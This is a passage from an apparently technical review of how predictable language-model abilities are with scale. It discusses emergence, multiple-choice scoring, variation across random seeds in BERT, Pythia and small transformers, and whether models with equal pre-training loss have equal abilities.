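*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), argues against judging emergence by the shape of the curve. An abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the sense used in physics, which requires a simpler description of the whole system that predicts its behaviour without reference to every part. Berti and colleagues would be most confident calling an ability emergent when researchers can identify a compact internal mechanism that produces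 it and change the behaviour by intervening on that mechanism. Researchers have not tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list this way. This stricter definition would exclude some real surprises whose mechanism nobody has found. For forecasters, whether an ability was predictable matters more than whether it counts as emergent.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

The exact-match calculation does not explain the irregular trends on multiple-choice tests, because their answers are very short. Schaeffer took up this problem with a different group, including Schoelkopf, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They analysed five model families on twelve benchmarks and traced each step in calculating a score.

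The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the right answer among all the text it could produce. The next step considers only the options on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

*p*<sub>choices</sub>(right) = *p*(right) / [*p*(right) + sum of *p*(wrong options)]

Finally, the model earns a point if the right option has the highest probability. From the rescaling step onward, the score depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one. In the paper's example, a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, since each wrong option then gets 0.2, but it is wrong if all 0.6 goes to a single wrong option.

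A larger model can give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and each of three wrong options 0.005, with the rest going to other text. It is marked correct because the right answer is the most probable option. A larger model gives the right answer 0.05, but it has also learned that one wrong option sounds plausible and gives that option 0.10, so it is marked wrong. Something like this is common, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases. A larger model is better at recognising what an answer to the question might look like, which raises the probability of the wrong options too.

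To see how much predictability is lost, the researchers measured, for each question, how closely models' results tracked training computation within a family. On a benchmark of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% after the rescaling step, and fell further when they scored answers only as right or wrong. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

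The Brier score hardly helps here, since it is calculated from the rescaled probabilities. It removes the abrupt change from 0 to 1, but it cannot recover information about the right answer that the rescaling has already mixed with information about the wrong ones. This is consistent with the earlier LaMDA result, because a curve can be smooth and still be hard to extrapolate.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the model's score stays the same if both are far behind the right option, but the model loses the point if one of them overtakes it. These shifts therefore do not cancel out across questions, and a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to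 rise together, but for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

### How often task scores follow a predictable trend

Emergence and falling scores might be rare exceptions that attract attention. To find out, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models the year before. They counted a trend as predictable if the score was close to a straight-line function of the pre-training loss after a simple transformation, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

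- *inverse*, where scores get worse as models improve at predicting text;
- *nonmonotonic*, where scores change direction, for instance rising and then falling;
- *noisy*, where scores improve overall but scatter widely;
- *trendless*, where no direction is visible;
- *breakthrough*, where scores are flat and then rise steeply, as in emergence.

Predicting from small models leads to different errors on these types of task. On a breakthrough task, results from small models suggest that scale does not help when it eventually will. On a nonmonotonic task, they may suggest steady progress that later reverses. A trendless average can also hide changes in the scores that make it up. Berti and colleagues describe work in which scores on easy and hard questions followed opposite curves, so the overall score appeared to stagnate.

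The 39% applies to one set of models and tests, and the same paper shows that results can depend on how loss is measured. Comparing models trained on different datasets requires measuring their loss on a common text, and the choice of text can change which models appear better even when their test answers stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another large public dataset. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the two groups followed the same trend when the common text came from C4. When the common text was program code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the RedPajama models appeared better by one measure of loss and the C4 models by the other.

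The researchers also compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and DataDecide, using models trained on some of the same datasets. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in DataDecide's, though the two versions of the test offered different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in DataDecide, mainly because those models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. The researchers excluded another test because one version of the testing software contained incorrect answers. Some of the irregularity in the 46 tasks may therefore come from the tests and the range of models available, and a different selection could give a figure well above or below 39%.

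A more optimistic result comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy *Q* directly from training computation *C*, with the formula

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*<sup>*α*</sup>

where *A* and *α* differ between benchmarks. This has the same form as the exact-match calculation, in which the negative logarithm of the score also falls as a power of scale, and it can produce a curve that is nearly flat, then steep, then flat again. On twelve popular benchmarks, forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times as much computation were wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest average error, 5.6 points, was on school mathematics problems.

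The main version of the formula needs a fixed dataset and a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, although a version with separate terms for parameters and data relaxes the second condition. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first subtract the score expected from guessing. They also leave models less than 5 points above chance out of the curve fit, because those results are too noisy. This is sensible for predicting the next model in a series that has already begun to improve, but it doesn't help with two models that are both still at chance. A factor of 6.7 in computation is also smaller than many of the gaps across which Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear.

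Other researchers have stopped looking for one formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the public DataDecide records to predict how task scores would develop. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual S-shaped formula. This average may understate the error on tasks whose scores change, because tasks that stay near chance are easy to predict and bring it down. It also measures something different from the count by Lourie and colleagues, since a task can fail to follow a straight line and still be fairly predictable to a method that has learned from many similar curves.

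The disagreement has narrowed but not disappeared. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes predictions of task performance as noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeat the 39% figure without recounting, but they also find that poor tuning can hide regular trends in loss among small models. They found no reliable trend when they tried 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Two small models may therefore score alike because one has a better design and the other has better-chosen settings, and the settings matter less as models grow.

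### Two small models with the same score

Suppose two small models both score zero on exact match in a test with ten-token answers, though one gets 30% of tokens right and the other 50%. Exact match will usually not distinguish them on a few hundred questions, but counting correct tokens will. If both then grow until their loss per token is a tenth of its earlier value, the exact-match formula gives scores of 30% and 50%.

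Now suppose that both models get 50% of tokens right. Counting correct tokens won't distinguish them, but they may still improve at different rates. If both grow a hundredfold in parameters, and loss falls as size to the power −0.3 for one recipe and −0.5 for the other (invented exponents), their exact-match scores will be about 18% and 50%. Detecting this difference early would require training models with each recipe at two or more small sizes, with enough tuning at each size to make the slopes meaningful.

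Two models can both score at chance on a multiple-choice test while one gives more probability to the right answers, which suggests that it has learned more. This difference may never appear in their scores. As that model grows, its score will rise only if the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong answer on more of the questions. A useful comparison therefore needs the probabilities of all the options, not just the right one.

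Later differences are hardest to predict when an ability depends on a mechanism that neither model has learned yet. In the Pythia experiments, the probability of the correct token could stay close to zero until shortly before the attention patterns formed. The logarithm of that probability might show an earlier sign, but in the one-layer network even the loss showed little visible change beforehand. Two models could therefore look equal on every score based on their answers, even the most fine-grained, until one of them learned the mechanism.

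## Repeated runs that differ only in their random seed

Two models may look equal until one of them happens to learn a mechanism. Researchers can measure how often chance alone produces such a pair by training the same model many times and changing only the random seed. This is the field's closest approach to a controlled experiment on early similarity, but it is expensive, and most of the models in these studies are small.

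### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a Google model that learned to fill in hidden words. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times, each time from the same pre-trained copy. They used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to train it to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

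The 100 models performed almost identically on new MNLI examples. Any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and on 72% either all 100 models were right or all 100 were wrong. Two models with 84% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 73% of the examples, so 93.1% agreement implies an average error consistency of at least 0.74.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the models HANS, a test built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on MNLI, but it fails when the word order changes the meaning. The results on some of the pairs where it fails were very different:

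| Test | Example of a false inference | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | – | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer", so the lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase after the subject | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so the doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers", so the senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

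Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that scores 0% must be applying the shortcut consistently. All 100 models did so almost every time on the passive sentences, so not every skill depended on the random seed. The models were fairly consistent with one another on five of HANS's six broad categories. The wide ranges in the table come from the sixth, which the researchers examined closely because it varied most.

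The split also appeared in the models' weights, though not in their MNLI scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 paper, describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by whether low-loss paths connect their weights. The models that handled the word-overlap examples were in a different low-loss region from those that failed.

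All 100 models started from the same pre-trained weights, so the experiment measured only the effect of chance during fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pre-training too would produce more variation.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named and generalised the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. Nothing in the procedure favours one of these models over another, so small chance differences between runs determine which one it returns. If the models behave differently on other kinds of data, the user gets one of those behaviours at random.

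Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast, and it shows how two models can agree early and disagree later. The standard equations have two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the average number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/*D*

so early case counts determine this difference but neither β nor *D*. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. Values of β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 fit, and so do β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. While the epidemic is small, the two forecasts are practically the same. But at the peak, the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 4.5%. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, two equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. More precise early counts would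 hardly help. A forecaster needs a different kind of evidence, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

The researchers then looked for the same problem in working systems. They pre-trained a larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, from five different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. The rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 unrelated ones.) Someone who wanted a model that did well on HANS would therefore have done little better by choosing the one with the best MNLI score than by choosing at random. The correlation between the standard MNLI score and the score on MNLI examples with added spelling errors reached about 0.4, so the standard score carried some information about a close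 variant of the same task.

A low correlation is unsurprising when the standard scores barely differ, because most of the remaining variation may be luck in the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this by fine-tuning a small BERT 1,000 times on another language task. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the models' true accuracy was only 0.21 points. The top 15% of seeds on one set of questions were just 0.09 points better than average on a second set. For the larger BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so the differences in test scores between seeds mostly reflected differences in true accuracy.

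Chance variation in the questions cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%. D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain differences between seeds in image recognition, using 50 trained copies of a standard network. On ordinary photographs, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was 0.1 percentage points, and the differences were about what randomly scattered errors would produce. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, around an average accuracy of only 20%. On a separate set of photographs with unusual settings and viewpoints, the seeds also differed by more than random errors would explain.

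Both accuracy and gender associations varied. In one task, BERT models rated how similar two sentences were, such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking". Depending on the seed, the correlation between how strongly a model associated jobs with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Two clusters of outcomes

Neither BERT study varied the size of the model, so their results can't show how chance interacts with emergence. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied both size and seed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. For their main task, addition, they trained small transformers from scratch on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this easier, they reversed the digits and added hints marking their positions. They trained 200 seeds at each of many sizes, and changed the size by adding either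 layers or attention heads.

At many sizes the results were bimodal. One group of runs could add the longer numbers well, another could not, and few runs fell in between. The smallest models all failed. Successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers (with eight heads in each) or two heads per layer (with six layers). Both the share of successful runs and their average score then rose gradually with size. Some runs can therefore succeed at sizes well below the size at which most do.

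Suppose, to take round numbers, that a successful run scores 80 and a failed one scores 0, and that the chance of success rises steadily over four model sizes:

| Chance of success | Mean score | Commonest score | Chance that two runs end up in different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0 | 18% |
| 40% | 32 | 0 | 48% |
| 60% | 48 | 80 | 48% |
| 90% | 72 | 80 | 18% |

The mean score rises in moderate steps, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 80 between the second and third sizes. Most published plots of ability against size show one run per size. With these figures, such a plot would show a single clean jump 68% of the time, but the jump could come before the second, third or fourth size. Another 28% of the time, the score would fall at least once from one size to the next. Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because models of different shapes would still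 have unrelated starting weights. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the same task and with the same settings, some seeds gave a sudden jump across sizes and others gave a nearly straight line.

Under this explanation, an individual model may really have or lack the ability, but there need not be a sharp threshold in size. The explanation also accounts for some scores that fall as models grow. On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, the mean score first fell and then rose as the researchers widened the models. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the mean fell at first only because the chance of success dropped.

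Exact-match scoring is an obvious suspect here. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition models with a continuous measure. For each sum they took the digit with the highest loss, and then averaged these losses over all the sums:

error = average over sums of (highest loss on any digit in the sum)

The runs still formed two clusters. The researchers used the worst digit because errors are rare, and an average over all the digits would hide them. Using a continuous measure removes the pass mark that the usual objection depends on, but it does not rule out every effect of scoring, because a continuous measure can still change steeply.

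The counting task also shows that a near-perfect score on familiar lengths may not reveal whether a model can generalise to longer ones. The models trained on counting sequences of up to length 30 and then had to produce sequences of length 60. Single-layer models were nearly perfect at length 30, but all of them failed at length 60, whatever their width or seed. Deeper models could succeed at length 60.

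### Similar splits in language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with about half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities, to random values. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture.

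With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%. With 10%, some still scored near 0%, but others scored 25% or more. With over 20%, all scored around 25% or higher. Guessing would give 25%, so a score near zero means the model was not producing a valid option. The models therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the test's format, and much less in general knowledge. A model three times as large, trained on the 10% mixture, learned the format consistently.

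The clusters also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU questions, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (*p* < 0.001). But their loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster.

All 80 models were partly reset copies of one original model, not independent training runs. They shared the same weights in every layer that was not reset, and the original model had already learned the format. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a damaged model recovers a skill from limited data, but it is weaker evidence about how a model first acquires one.

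A third experiment did use models trained from scratch, though on simple artificial English. The models had to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so moving the first to the front and moving the main one to the front give the same, correct question. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main one works, and moving the first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fitted both rules. The test used sentences for which the rules give different questions, so a model that always follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that always follows the other scores 0%.

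Zhao and colleagues trained each design with 80 different seeds. The three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70%, so most of them applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer models, trained with the same recipe, split into opposite groups, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0%. The observer would have learned from the smaller models that the recipe did not yet produce a consistent rule, but not which rule any particular larger model would adopt.

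### How chance affects the repetition task

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so their experiments don't show what happens during a run. Baherwani and colleagues studied this in the public Pythia runs, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes. In their simplest task, the model reads a string of numbers, then the same string again without its last number, and has to supply that number. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds solved the task by the end of training. At smaller sizes, only some seeds solved it. The seeds that succeeded did so at different points in training.

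Ten successes out of ten do not show that every seed would succeed, since even with a true success rate of 74%, all ten runs would succeed about 5% of the time. The researchers also counted a model as successful if it got one particular prompt right. When they tried several prompts of the same kind on the 410-million-parameter models, only seven of the ten seeds solved all of them. The size at which success becomes common also depends on the task. Most seeds of models with about 124 million parameters still could not reliably work out which of two named people receives something.

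To solve the repetition task, a model needs two kinds of attention head that work together. They form what researchers call the induction mechanism. Suppose that a text contains "green tea" and later the word "green" again:

1. In one layer, a previous-token head draws information from the position just before each token. The position of "tea" now holds a record that the preceding token was "green".
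2. In a later layer, a copying head at the second "green" compares the current token with these records. The best match is at "tea", so the head gives most of its attention to that position.
3. The copying head passes on the identity of the token it finds there, which raises the probability that "tea" comes next.

The same steps work for a pair of tokens that the model has never seen together, so the mechanism can continue an arbitrary string of numbers. It needs both heads, because the copying head finds its match in the other head's records, and nothing else uses those records. This dependence may help explain why the ability appears so abruptly.

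Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the later performance by inserting attention patterns from one checkpoint into the one before it. They could do this because an attention head's output is the product of two tables, *S* and *V*. *S* contains the attention weights, which set how much each position draws from each earlier one, and *V* contains the information available at each position. The researchers ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that could solve it and recorded the attention weights, *S*′. They then ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before it and replaced the head's output *SV* with *S*′*V*, so that the head combined the earlier checkpoint's information using the later checkpoint's attention weights.

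The researchers replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns with the later checkpoint's, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the right answer. They then replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together. The earlier checkpoint needed little more than these new patterns, so it already had most of what the task required, and the main obstacle was learning where to attend. Some improvement was guaranteed, though not how much, because the researchers chose the 16 heads for helping on that same prompt. The method also needs the later checkpoint, so it can explain an ability that has already appeared but cannot by itself predict one.

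Larger models may succeed more often because they have more heads. In small networks trained on artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads sped up learning, and they suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern. If, for illustration, each head had an independent 1% chance of finding it, a model with 20 heads would succeed 18% of the time and one with 200 heads 87% of the time. Independent searches would produce the gradual rise in success rates that Zhao and colleagues observed, but neither group has shown that heads in real language models search independently.

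### What stays the same across seeds

Most results for the same Pythia runs varied much less between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on standard tests was similar for nearly all the seeds of a given size. They defined an outlier as a run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size on the four tests where the models did better than chance. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. They were also the only runs whose loss had suddenly spiked during training, so in these cases the problem was visible in an ordinary training record.

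The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of information from the models' internal activity, including parts of speech, names and topics. Over the models' training, the probes' performance changed in much the same way for every seed. This shows that the runs made similar information available at similar times, though they may have stored or used it differently.

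These results are compatible with bimodal abilities, because an accuracy score averages over many questions that draw on different skills. If a skill matters for only 2% of the questions, acquiring it can change the score by at most 2 points. The table of success rates above also implies that seeds differ most at model sizes where success and failure are about equally likely. Far below or above those sizes, nearly all runs agree. For example, all ten of the largest models passed the repetition test, including the two outliers.

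Although the averages were stable, individual answers differed considerably between runs, even at the end of training. A model with 410 million parameters is also small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the checkpoints are not public.

### How path-dependent training is

Training is path-dependent if the finished model depends heavily on chance details, such as its starting weights or the order of its data. An observer who knows the training recipe and scale can largely ignore the seed if path dependence is weak, but may have to treat two runs as different models if it is strong, even when nothing distinguishes them yet.

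*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) supports the case for strong path dependence. The researchers made an extremely small change to one of two otherwise identical runs. When they did this early in training, the runs reliably ended with different weights, with a region of higher loss between them. The differences remained after the researchers matched up the networks' units, so they were not merely a matter of the same units appearing in a different order. The later they made the change, the less it mattered, and the effect faded quickly. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mentions research that found lasting traces of the seed in finished language models.

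By contrast, the Pythia runs were stable. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a close study of how one model's internal organisation develops, also found the same large-scale structure in all four seeds it analysed. One feature, a group of tokens related to spacing, developed differently across the seeds. Some tokens broke away from the main body of the map in only two of the runs. The researchers did not study the additional seeds closely and do not know why the runs differed.

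Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a different model. Two runs can have distant weights, or recognisable traces of their seeds, and still have the same abilities, so the experiments on weights cannot settle whether chance affects what a model can do. The BERT and addition experiments are better evidence, and they show that chance can affect abilities, at least for some abilities and model sizes.

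A small Pythia model that never solved the repetition task may be stuck, or it may have only needed a longer run. We can't tell which from the records, because they stop at the same step for every model. The failed addition models look more permanently stuck, because Zhao and colleagues trained them until they had learned the lengths in the training data, and more training on that data would probably have changed them little. But some networks generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

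Forecasters most need to know when in training chance decides whether a model gains an ability. A checkpoint saved after that point already contains information about the outcome, even if its behaviour does not show it yet, but no measurement of an earlier checkpoint could reveal the outcome. To test whether the outcome is already decided at a given checkpoint, researchers can train several copies of it further, each with a different seed, and see how often they end up with the same ability.

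The BERT studies come close to this design, with fine-tuning as the later stage. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 models from one pre-trained copy and got very different results on HANS, so the pre-trained copy did not determine the scores. D'Amour and colleagues used five pre-trained copies, which allows a rough estimate of how much the choice of copy mattered. By a standard calculation from their published statistics, about 16% of the variance in HANS scores lay between the pre-trained copies and 84% among fine-tunings of the same copy. For one of the tests with added spelling errors, about 55% of the variance lay between the copies. Five copies are too few for precise figures, and fine-tuning on a narrow task may differ from the second half of pre-training. But on these figures, even a perfect examination of the pre-trained models would have left most of the variation in HANS scores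 unpredictable.

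## Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

The hundred BERT models had nearly equal scores on their standard test but very different scores on HANS. Developers of large models usually track pre-training loss, and often treat two models with the same loss as equally good. If they are right, loss would be very useful for early comparisons, because it can be measured from the first step of training, long before most test scores rise above chance. The evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities is strong when researchers hold the data fixed and test the models without further training, but much weaker when they train the models further or when an ability matters for only a small part of the text.

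### One curve for models of different sizes

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on twelve sets of questions, six in each language. The questions covered general knowledge, reading, common sense, exams and mathematical word problems, and the models answered from prompts, without fine-tuning.

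When the researchers plotted scores against loss, the results for all three model sizes fell on a single curve for each test. A small model late in training and a large model early in training had about the same score if they had the same loss. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994.

Most of those checkpoints came from the middle of a run, before the learning rate had finished falling. The researchers therefore trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each to the end of its schedule on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models also fell largely on common curves. So did most published results for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters and a different training mixture. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which scored below smaller models with the same loss during the first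 tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused this.

Even a correlation of −0.994 allows some variation in scores at the same loss. If the scores along a curve have a standard deviation of 15 points, individual checkpoints will typically lie about 1.6 points from a straight line. This is small compared with the change over a whole run but similar to the gaps between many competing recipes.

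At all three model sizes, scores on four of the twelve tests stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder, since a reading test with much the same format as MMLU improved from the start. They propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

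They also checked whether the threshold was an artifact of the scoring method. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the right option showed the same turning point as accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, fell before the threshold, but it stayed no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can improve to that level without learning any answers. If it is always certain of option A, it averages 1.5, and it can halve that score by spreading its probability evenly across the options.

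Suppose that two of these models both have a loss of 2.4 and both score 25% on MMLU. The common curve implies that their scores will still match when each has reached a loss of 2.2, but not when either will get there, or whether it will. For a fixed amount of data, Du and colleagues use a standard formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters:

*L*(*N*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + (*N*<sub>0</sub>/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>

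Here *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and *N*<sub>0</sub> and *α* are constants. An ability with a loss threshold *η* then appears once

*N* ≥ *N*<sub>0</sub> (*η* − *L*<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−1/*α*</sup>

If *α* is 0.2 and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is 1.7 (invented values), a model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.4 would need about 5.4 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2. If *L*<sub>∞</sub> were 1.9 instead, it would need about 13 billion. The forecaster also has to know the threshold, and Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it.

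### Equal loss across different designs

All of Du and colleagues' own models shared one design. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what happens when the design changes too. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models and some from their own runs of two architectures with about 420 million parameters: Llama, a transformer, and Mamba. For each combination of design and data, they fitted a curve linking the loss on general text, *L*<sub>text</sub>, to the loss on the correct answers to test questions, *L*<sub>task</sub>:

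*L*<sub>task</sub> ≈ *K* (*L*<sub>text</sub> − *E*<sub>text</sub>)<sup>*κ*</sup> + *E*<sub>task</sub>

The two *E* terms are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and *K* and *κ* set the shape of the curve. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the original curve.

Changing the model's size, the length of text it could see or the training settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture made a small one. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The pattern is visible in their largest matched pairs, each of which had trained on about 8 billion tokens:

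| Training data | Loss on that data, both models | Average task loss, Mamba | Average task loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, copyrighted parts removed) | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The two architectures are close in every row, though not always equal. Most of the gap in the first row comes from easy school science questions, where Mamba had a loss of 5.27 and Llama had 5.73. With the other two datasets, Llama was slightly better on these questions.

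The differences between datasets are much larger. Of the three Mamba models, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu was the worst at predicting SlimPajama, a broad collection of text that none of them had trained on. Its loss was 3.78, against 3.50 for the Pile model and 3.61 for the C4 model. But it had the lowest loss on the correct answers to MMLU questions, at 2.14 against 4.51 and 5.04.

The curves fitted well overall, even on a test of hard science questions where Mamba never scored above chance. They fitted less well for some checkpoints with high loss, mostly from early in training. The one outlier among the LLaMA models also came from early in training. Loss may therefore be a less reliable guide to ability early in training, which is when an observer would most want to use it.

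Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not the share of questions answered correctly, so their result does not guarantee equal accuracy.

In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues base a method on this link, which they call the perplexity–capability correspondence. If equal loss means equal ability, a developer can choose between designs by finding which one reaches a given loss with the least compute. They rely mostly on evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but they checked one case themselves by comparing transformers that differed in the position of their normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal activity within a steady range. On a few easy tests, both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. They accept that the correspondence does not hold when the training data changes, so it cannot help a developer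 choose between datasets.

### Equal loss and unequal scores on synthetic text

Models with the same average loss could still differ in what they can do, so the common curves are an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for exceptions by training models on artificial text. Their main source of text was a randomly generated grammar that builds each sentence as a tree of phrases. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the exact probability of every hidden token, and from that the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196.

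They then tested what else the models had learned. In each task, the aim was to identify the type of phrase at a certain place in the tree. The researchers froze the model and trained only a simple linear classifier on its internal representations. They compared three ways of reaching almost the same loss:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
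| Training with an added aim of doing badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same architecture and 235 million parameters each. On task B, the second did worse than an ordinary model with only 9 million. The look-up table stood for a hypothetical model, rather than a trained network, that represents a sentence only as the list of correct probabilities for its tokens. Such a model has the lowest possible loss, but it scored worst on both tasks. The ordinary model's representations therefore contained useful information beyond what the model needed for its output, in a form that a simple classifier could read.

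The researchers deliberately made the second model bad at later tasks, so the result shows that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but not that normal training would make them differ. Two of their other comparisons are closer to normal practice. In one, models kept improving on the tasks after their loss had levelled off. In the other, larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The larger models' gain was 6.9% on text from the grammar, 4.5% on text from a simpler random process, and 2.0% on the text most like ordinary language, which was generated by one of Meta's OPT models with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens.

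### Flat and sharp solutions

Liu and colleagues link these differences to a property of the weights called flatness. A small random change to all the weights hardly raises the loss of a flat solution but greatly raises the loss of a sharp one, even if both had the same loss before the change.

The measure they use is the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal, is the total curvature. If every weight receives an independent random nudge with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, then near a minimum

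average rise in loss ≈ ½ *σ*<sup>2</sup> × trace of the Hessian

so a smaller trace means a flatter solution. On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7%. The deliberately impaired one had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. Among ordinary models of increasing size, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Nobody instructs the training algorithm to look for flat solutions. The explanation is that random noise in training pushes it towards them:

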